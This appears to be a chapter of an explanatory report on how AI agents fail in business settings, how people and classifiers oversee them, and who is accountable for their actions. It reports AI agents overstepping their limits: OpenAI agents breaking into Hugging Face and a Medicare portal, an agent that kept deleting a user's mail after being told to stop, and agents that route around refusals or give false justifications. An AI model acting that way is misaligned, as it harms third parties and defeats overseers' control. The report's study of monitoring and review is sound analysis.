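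Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss shows both properties in ordinary software. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight had stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. The function relied on a counter to stop buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on switch. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

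When the market opened on 1 August, seven of the eight servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or $440 million by some accounts.

None of the earlier changes had done any harm by itself, and Knight did not anticipate their interaction. The tight coupling came from the speed of trading and from missing connections between the controls. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the program sending the trades. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Senior employees saw huge positions building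 up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit could not stop any trades. The SEC (2013) faulted Knight's reviews for focusing on whether existing controls worked rather than on how the trading program might malfunction.

AI agents probably increase interactive complexity. Knight's engineers could in principle have read the old code and found the dangerous path through it, but nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take. The refund agent's notes make this worse, because another model may read them months later and interpret them differently.

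Whether agents tighten the coupling depends more on how a business uses them. Replacing a clerk who takes two minutes per refund with an agent that takes seconds leaves less time for someone to notice a problem. But the retailer could hold all payments for an hour without changing how the agent works. An agent can even add slack. A fixed script ignores any message its programmer did not plan for, whereas an agent assigned to read Knight's 97 emails might have asked someone what "Power Peg disabled" meant.

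Researchers who study "high reliability organisations", such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, dispute Perrow's pessimism. They point out that some organisations run dangerous systems for years without a catastrophe, through constant training and extensive checking. A company that bought an agent to save on staff may not want to pay for that.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

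The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 was a cascade in ordinary infrastructure. Microsoft blamed "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Its later post-incident report also ruled out AI tools as a cause, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

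ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) gives the explanation posted by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive. In July, Microsoft began installing a software change on the gateway servers that carry traffic to its services. The change contained a defect that could make a server stop responding under certain loads. The defect caused no visible trouble for more than three months, and Microsoft's load tests missed it because they ran mostly on less powerful machines than those the defect affected most.

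Early on 12 November, an automatic process moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, to the gateway that also handled Exchange Online, its email service. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. About 15 hours later, at the busiest time of day in the United States, servers began to stop responding. Microsoft's systems rerouted traffic from the failed servers to those still working. This normally keeps services available, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), but this time it overloaded more servers, and in less than two hours over 80% were unresponsive.

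Such a failure speeds up because the remaining servers must take on the load of those that fail. If ten servers share the traffic equally and each can carry 1.5 times its normal load, the service can survive losing three of them. After a fourth fails, the other six must each carry almost 1.7 times their normal load, so they fail too. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the problem at Microsoft, but they also failed. The company now plans smaller failure zones, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

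Exchange Online and the services that depended on it were down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. Businesses that used AI agents to handle Microsoft email lost that ability regardless of their AI provider. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that OpenAI recorded more errors than usual in its Microsoft 365 connector, and the mail, calendar and search tools in Anthropic's connector returned errors for many requests.

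A company that pays for a second agent as a backup can overestimate its protection if both agents depend on the same service. Suppose each agent is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If half of each agent's downtime comes from outages of the same email service, both are unavailable about 0.5% of the time, or around 44 hours a year.

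### Payments that time out

An outage also interrupts work that agents have already started. Suppose the refund agent sends a payment request and the connection fails before it receives a reply. The payment system may never have received the request, may have rejected it, or may have paid the customer without its confirmation reaching the agent. The agent gets the same timeout error in all three cases. If the system has already paid, sending the request again could refund the customer $100 for a $50 kettle.

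If an outage interrupts 100 refunds after the payment system has completed 40 of them, repeating all 100 could overpay customers by $2,000. Abandoning the rest would leave 60 customers without the $3,000 they are owed. To avoid both errors, the retailer must either find out which payments went through or use a payment system that can recognise a repeated request.

Programmers usually make the request idempotent, which means that sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once. The harness gives each refund a unique identifier, and the payment system stores the identifier with the result. If another request arrives with that identifier, the payment system returns the stored result without paying again.

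This protection works only if the identifier stays the same on every attempt, so the harness should create it once for each refund. If the model generates a new one each time, the payment system will treat a repeat as a new refund. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion article about the November outage, adds that systems keep identifiers only for a certain time and that an earlier approval may no longer be valid. If the payment system deleted identifiers after 12 hours, it could not have recognized a repeat after a 24-hour outage. A clerk might also have refunded the customer by another method in the meantime.

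An agent's flexibility creates a further problem. A fixed script that gets no reply can only repeat the request or stop, but an agent told to settle the case might try store credit or a bank transfer instead, and the payment system would not recognise either as a repeat. The agent could also use this flexibility to check the payment history before trying anything else, if it had read access and an instruction to do so, although the history might be out of date just after an outage.

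Retries can also overload a recovering system. If the agent attempts a refund three times, the harness calls the connector three times per attempt, and the connector tries each request three times, one refund can generate 27 requests. During Microsoft's recovery, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as they came back, and some stopped responding again. Agents are not known to have contributed, but agents that keep retrying would add to such traffic.

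*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents with agents in live use, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. The catalogue covers only known cases, so it does not estimate how often such incidents occur.

Stopping all work is not always safe either. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical hospital purchasing agent that orders medical supplies just before its connection fails. The supplier accepts the order, but the agent never receives the confirmation. Retrying without checking could lead to a second shipment, while a complete halt could delay supplies that the hospital urgently needs. The article suggests that buyers ask a vendor to simulate this case, with an employee verifying the order through another channel before the agent reconnects. The buyer can then check whether there is exactly one order.

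Some organisations dealt with the November outage by allowing more time. The council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed over the weekend while Microsoft's services recovered, then reopened them one at a time after checks. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended legal deadlines nationwide for two days because lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents. Microsoft extended the time Exchange Online would keep retrying delayed messages from 24 to 48 hours, and El Cronista reports that no business messages were permanently lost. Retrying is a good policy for email, since a duplicate message does little harm, but it needs more care with payments.

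### Whether agents have already caused large cascades

Stein's study of agent tools concludes that the structural risks of agents "are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". Stein uses the term for harms that arise when agents replace people on a large scale, such as many financial agents withdrawing money at once or agents flooding an emergency phone line. Smaller cascades have happened; the PocketOS deletion, for example, left rental businesses unable to identify their customers.

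The November outages support Stein's view, at least for the largest failures. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, argues that people were too quick to blame AI for a run of failures between 11 and 17 November, many of which had simpler causes. Microsoft's account is detailed enough to explain its outage without an agent as a cause. Microsoft sells agents and has an interest in clearing them of blame, but making false claims in a report to its customers would be a serious risk.

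A postmortem, the investigation a company writes up after an incident, may miss an agent's part in it. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing teams of agents, found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal, and that language models asked to judge the cause of a failure could disagree even when they had identical information. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three human experts read logs of failed runs to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step. They were also unsure about some cases and had to settle them by discussion. A shared access token may also hide an agent's involvement.

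The answer can also depend on how far back an investigator goes. According to the Cato Institute, the problems at banks and the National Security Agency that week came from a rapid series of security updates, which fixed weaknesses AI had discovered. In that account, no agent failed, but AI increased the number of changes staff had to make in a short time. The Cato Institute counts these discoveries in AI's favour, because attackers might otherwise have found the weaknesses first.

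The count of small failures is more likely to be missing cases than the count of large ones. An outage that stops email around the world attracts engineers, journalists and regulators, who are likely to ask whether an agent was involved. If the retailer's agent paid 40 customers twice after a lost connection, the accounts department would probably correct the $2,000 overpayment and record it as a payment error.

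## Human review and monitoring

When the accounts department corrects those 40 duplicate refunds, it is auditing the agent's work after the money has gone. A clerk who had to approve each refund might have refused the second payment to the same customer. An employee watching payments go out might have suspended the agent after the first few duplicates.

### Approval, supervision and audit

People can check an agent's work at three points. Human approval means that a person consents to a particular action before the agent carries it out. Supervision means watching the work in progress and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's February data suggested that experienced Claude Code users do this habitually. An audit examines finished work. Supervision and audits are both forms of monitoring, which means observing an agent's actions to detect and stop harm.

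None of these is a real check unless the person has time, information, competence and the power to stop or correct the agent. For the refund agent, that would mean:

| | Approval | Supervision | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About two minutes per refund | Enough to react before many more payments go out | Enough to examine cases while the retailer can still correct them |
| Information | The order, the customer's message and her earlier refunds | Live payments and the usual daily pattern | A full record of what the agent read and did |
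| Competence | Knowing the returns policy | Recognising an unusual pattern | Tracing an error through several systems |
| Power | Refusing the payment | Cutting off the agent's access to payments | Recovering money and changing the agent's set-up |

A supervisor has the least time to review each case, because at 2,000 requests a day the agent starts a new one every 43 seconds on average. A supervisor who spends two minutes on a doubtful refund will miss the start of almost three other cases.

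Human approval often fails because the reviewer has too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and computer files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (a few reports belong to both groups). For example, an agent might ask permission to run setup.py without showing what the script does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the missing information may also lie outside the action itself. For example, a clerk who sees only a customer's name and "$50" cannot know that the agent gave the same customer store credit an hour earlier.

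A person can also spot a problem and be unable to stop it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. She could have been sure of stopping it only by revoking its access to the inbox. Even a refusal that takes effect may block only one way of doing a task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

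### Anthropic's comparison of people and a classifier

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that auto mode had replaced this default on individual and team plans. In auto mode, a classifier based on a language model checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user.

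To support the change, Anthropic compared the classifier with people in a coding study, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

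The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. The rest of the results follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
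| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands may also have been harder for people to recognise. Testers blocked only six of the missed commands, however, which is too few to be sure.

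Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect fatigue, but some of it could also come from differences between testers. Anthropic does not report how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who saw it late may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers had little reason to be careful, since the code was not theirs and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The classifier was also designed to stop commands like the ones in the test. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports that the version it describes wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 17% of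 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because auto mode was optional then, and users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the system flagged each type.

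Anthropic was justifying a product change, and its post promotes the longer unattended sessions that auto mode allows. The 13.6% figure may still be accurate, but it describes how paid testers treated routine prompts, and a clerk who is accountable for the money may do better. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Its earlier post called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who already examines every action carefully.

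Review is worth paying for only if the retailer's clerks stop enough of the wrong refunds. Clerks who stop 80% of them save $800 a day. If they stopped only 13.6%, they would save $136 a day for about 67 hours of work, or roughly $2 an hour.

### What a high approval rate shows

When most requests are harmless, careful and careless reviewers have similar approval rates. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading, but a user who studied every request would also approve 97% if that share were harmless. The refund agent decides 99% of cases correctly, so out of 2,000 refunds, a perfect clerk would approve 1,980 (99%), a clerk who caught half the errors would approve 1,990 (99.5%), and a clerk who never looked would approve all 2,000. To tell these clerks apart, the retailer would have to plant wrong refunds among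 the real ones, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users don't approve everything out of habit, although the gap doesn't directly measure how careful they are, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach. A plan is also easier to judge than a single request, because it describes what the agent will do in terms of the user's own goal. The retailer might likewise gain more from asking a manager how the agent should interpret a new returns policy than from asking clerks to approve each refund under it.

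Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes such choices to prompts that appear too often and tell users too little. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust.

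### Independent studies of approval

Yan tested approval with 113 American residents who worked outside the software industry, following an analysis plan published before the main data collection. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Eleven were needed for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

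Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that a language model had flagged. These included all seven excessive actions, but the group blocked only 53.9% of them. When an automatic check refers actions to a person for approval, its effectiveness is limited by that person's judgement.

Yan's participants blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers, and differences in study design may explain why. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants saw only 18 actions, and more than a third were excessive, so they had frequent reminders to be careful. The actions were also milder. Most people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have considered helpful. The two rates measure different things, and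 neither predicts how well a retailer's clerks would do.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a business should not take its staff's confidence in an approval system as evidence that it works.

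### Automation bias

Automation bias, as well as fatigue, can lead people to approve mistakes. It is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in several kinds of work with AI, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. A clerk might approve an unwarranted refund because the agent recommended it, or miss a suspicious case because the agent did not flag it.

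*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Even among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working product, and were wrong far more often than a business would tolerate.

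The effect looks smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of specialists who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the proportion was above 25%. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 560 include cases with correct advice, so the share would be higher among cases with wrong advice alone. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

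Explaining the AI's recommendations to reviewers may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can even increase over-reliance unless checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation can reduce over-reliance. The retailer could show a clerk the customer's message and the order, ask for her decision, and only then show her the agent's. That would force her to read the case, but it would take up most of the time the agent was meant to save.

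### Review capacity

Reviewing 2,000 refunds a day would take 67 hours, which is more than eight clerks could do in eight-hour shifts without a break. At 20,000 refunds a day, the agent could keep up with more computing power, but careful review would take about 667 hours and more than 80 clerks. The original staff would have 12 seconds to review each refund.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked this problem across 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests are proposed software changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. The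 company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number without human review grew much faster. The share without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total volume about tripled, so the number grew roughly ninefold if the figures share a baseline.

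The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures would miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. The lost human reviews may have caught few problems, the automated reviews may have replaced them adequately, or the consequences may not have appeared yet. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new software projects.

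*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that AI-written pull requests typically had a lower rate of human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears once the analysis weights the results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI heavily more than how reviewers treat AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds no recorded review on 61% of pull requests by agents in popular projects. But maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so some of those pull requests had an unrecorded human check.

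Software companies can usually reverse a bad change, so light review is less dangerous for them than for a business whose agent sends money. But sending every action to a person for review can also increase risk. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and argues that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five, because each request makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one carelessly. This finding comes from modelling, not a test with human reviewers, but it is consistent with the decline in Anthropic's experiment.

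The retailer could instead audit a random sample of 100 refunds a day, which would take a little over three hours. With a 1% error rate, the sample would contain one wrong refund on average and would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. If the agent misread a new policy and its error rate jumped to 10%, the clerk would find about ten wrong refunds and could report the problem that day. Sampling is much worse at finding a single serious error. If the agent emailed the customer list to a stranger during one of the 2,000 cases, the sample would have only a 5% chance of including that case. Even if it did, the email would already have been sent, so actions of this kind need a check beforehand.

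### Why harmful actions are hard to spot

Computer systems keep logs of their activity, which include actions that nobody reviews. Many security alarms detect failed logins or requests from unknown accounts. These alarms miss an agent's mistakes because the agent is using a valid credential to do something its account is allowed to do.

A harmful action may also look normal in the log. A $50 refund to a customer who never returned her kettle produces the same entry as a $50 refund to one who did. Someone can detect the problem only by comparing the entry with the warehouse's records, or by noticing that refunds on one product have risen from 2% of sales to 20%. A series of permitted steps can also cause harm. Opening a customer's record, copying an address into a note and sending an email are all part of the refund agent's job, but together they could reveal one customer's address to another.

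Some of the evidence may belong to other companies. The retailer's harness records the model's tool calls, but a payment company, an email provider and the supplier's portal each keep separate logs. These companies may use different clocks and case numbers, and delete old entries on different schedules. An investigator at the retailer may need each company's permission to see the relevant entries.

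Even complete logs may not identify the agent if it uses an employee's account or shares a service account with other programs.

An automatic monitor can search far more entries than people can, but people still have to check its alarms. Anthropic's earlier classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of excessive ones. A second stage then rechecked the flagged actions, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The refund agent makes about 10,000 tool calls a day. At the same false alarm rates, the fast filter alone would produce about 850 false alarms a day, which would take 28 hours to check at two minutes each. The full system would produce about 40, which would take 80 minutes, but it would miss more excessive actions.

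### What a useful record contains

Khoo and colleagues give three purposes for recording an agent's work: finding faults afterwards, detecting unusual behaviour as it happens and establishing accountability. For any of these, the retailer would need more than a list of completed payments. It would need to record the time, tool, exact request and result of each action, along with the agent's own identity, the credential it used, and the versions of the model and instructions that were running. To trace a wrong refund to its cause, an investigator would also need the material the agent had read, such as the customer's email and the order details as they appeared at the time.

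Each request should have one case number that appears in every system it touches, so that staff can match a payment to the email that led to it. If a person approved the action, the record should include their name, what the screen showed them and how long they took. It should also confirm that the approved action was the one that ran. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one approved. The agent should not be able to alter or delete the record, because otherwise a mistake that emptied a database could also remove the evidence.

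Such records hold copies of customers' messages and addresses, so the retailer has another store of private data to protect. A full record of every case also takes far more storage than a list of payments.

The model's own explanation is a poor substitute, as with the PocketOS agent's "confession", because the model cannot consult a separate record of its decision. For a similar reason, the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's commentary. The agent might produce a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had already given permission. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of excessive actions when it was also given the commentary and the tools' output.

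Text that a model writes while working is more useful than an explanation it writes on request, because it is part of what led to the action. It can still leave out the factor that mattered most. The retailer could get better evidence by rerunning the case with one thing changed. If staff remove a sentence from the customer's email and the agent then consistently refuses the refund over several runs, that sentence probably influenced the original decision.

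### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take to discover what an agent has done, even at a leading AI company. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Both incidents involved internal agents under test rather than products deployed by a business, and the agents in the July case had reduced safeguards. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often commercial agents do such things, but the delays in detection could happen with any agent.

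| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity began | 10 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identified it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Affected organisation became aware | 13–16 July | 11 September |
| First notice from OpenAI | 20–21 July | 10 September |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion that week, after activity over a weekend. Hugging Face used language models to analyse the more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log, and finished in hours instead of the usual days. But it still did not know whose model was responsible. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

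OpenAI could have identified the agents but was not looking at Hugging Face's systems, so each company had only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams had seen agents with unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of the activity. An alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI led to the investigation that made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible through a conversation with Hugging Face, when it asked for some credentials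 to be cancelled and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

The Medicare access took much longer to discover. The agent was researching medical spending when it got into the portal in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

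The shutdown came 88 days after the access. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to tell the agency, which acted 5 days later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day before the email because the access began on 18 June in the United States. OpenAI said it spent the time after its discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The agency's handling added a short delay because staff checked the inbox once a day and it attracted hoaxes.

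The agent accessed some non-public material, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. The small scale of the access may partly explain why nobody at the agency noticed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government will investigate why its systems failed to detect the access. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the access without the company's email.

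OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data with AI models. Such a search depends on old records, so a business that deleted its agent's logs after 30 days could not have found an access from 54 days earlier.

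## Accountability and liability for an agent's actions

OpenAI's search of old records could show which of its agents had entered other organisations' systems. Deciding who should be held accountable for the agents' actions, and who should pay for them, requires more than these records.

### Causing harm, answering for it and paying for it

Suppose the refund agent pays $500 to the customer with the $50 kettle. The agent caused the overpayment, since the money would not have moved without its request. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain an action and bear its consequences. Accountability for the overpayment probably falls on the manager who runs the refund process. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate someone for harm or to accept a penalty for it. The overpayment creates no liability, because the retailer lost its own money and nobody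 else has a claim.

If the agent emails one customer's address to another, the retailer may be liable even though no employee was careless. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), from the law firm Dickinson Wright, says of an AI agent, "You can't sue it, fine it, or put it in jail." The agent cannot compensate the customer because it has no money, and its account of its own reasons is unreliable.

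### The chain behind the refund agent

At least six parties influence what the refund agent does, and any of them could contribute to the $450 overpayment.

| Party | What it controls | A possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training and updates | An update makes the model worse at reading order totals. |
| Product vendor | The harness and its default settings | The product leaves payment approval off by default. |
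| Connector maker | The tools and their descriptions | The refund tool accepts amounts larger than the order. |
| Deployer (the retailer) | The task, the credentials and the money spent on checks | The agent's token has no payment limit. |
| Process owner (the refunds manager) | The returns policy and the response to errors | The manager ignores earlier reports of overpayments. |
| Employee (the clerk) | Individual approvals | The clerk approves the payment without reading the amount. |

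One company can fill several of these roles. For example, OpenAI both built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Dickinson Wright points out that an employee can start using an agent without telling the IT or legal department. The business is then a deployer without knowing it, and the agent has no process owner.

The process owner matters because a deployer is an organisation. Making "the retailer" accountable does not identify who is responsible for investigating an overpayment, repaying a customer or suspending the agent.

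### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly answer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had control over what produced it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can neither foresee nor control its particular acts.
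3. Therefore, they do not deserve blame for the harm those acts cause.

The machine cannot deserve blame either, so nobody deserves it. Matthias applied this conclusion to legal liability as well as moral blame. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

Matthias wrote about machines that change their behaviour as they learn from experience. The model in a commercial agent usually stays the same between updates, but the second premise can still hold, because nobody can list every sequence of actions the agent might choose. The retailer could not have known that the agent would misread this customer's order on this day.

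However, the retailer did know that the agent decides about 20 cases a day wrongly. A haulage company that sends out lorries with worn brakes cannot predict which one will crash, but people still blame it for the crash. A company is to blame if it foresaw the kind of harm and could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. The retailer also controlled the agent's scope. It chose to let the agent make payments, and it could have asked for a token with a $200 limit.

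This reply is weaker for unfamiliar harms. Before 2026, a small company might reasonably not have expected a coding agent to search for a token, as the PocketOS agent did. A company that uses the same setup today has less of an excuse, because the case received wide coverage. The gap that Matthias described should therefore shrink for each type of failure as more people learn about it, although agents may keep failing in new ways.

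Another reply concerns the number of people involved. Political theorists call this "the problem of many hands", a term Dennis Thompson used in 1980 for decisions by public officials. Nobody in the refund chain had complete control over the overpayment, but each party may have had some. If the connector maker allowed excessive refunds, the retailer set no payment limit and the clerk did not read the amount, all three contributed and each could have prevented the loss. Working out their shares of responsibility is difficult in practice, especially when each company holds its own logs and has a reason to blame the others.

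An agent may still cause harm when everyone took reasonable care. Nobody deserves blame in such cases, as in many accidents that involve no AI, but someone can still have a duty to explain what happened. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats missing blame and missing explanation as separate problems. A business can fix the second by naming a process owner before anything goes wrong.

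The law can make someone pay for harm even if they were not to blame. Employers are often liable for employees' mistakes, and manufacturers can be liable for defective products even if they were careful. This undermines the step from blame to liability in Matthias's argument. Liability without blame also lets lawmakers place a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply.

Suppose a faulty refund tool costs each of 500 retailers $1,000 a year, and its maker could repair it for $50,000. The repair would save the retailers $500,000 a year, but no single retailer would pay $50,000 to save $1,000 a year. If the maker had to cover the losses, it would have a strong reason to repair the tool. But if it had to cover every loss, the retailers would have less reason to limit their own tokens, which only they can do. Putting all liability on one party weakens the others' incentives to prevent losses.

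### Blame for the nearest person

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. These operators take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, even though they had little control over the system.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious errors, but automation had also left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them suddenly in an emergency.

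A refund clerk could end up in a similar position. If she has only 12 seconds for each refund, she will approve some wrong ones, and the log will accurately record her approval. An investigator who checks only the log will blame her and miss the manager who set the workload. The clerk should be accountable for the approvals only if she had the time, information and power to refuse them.

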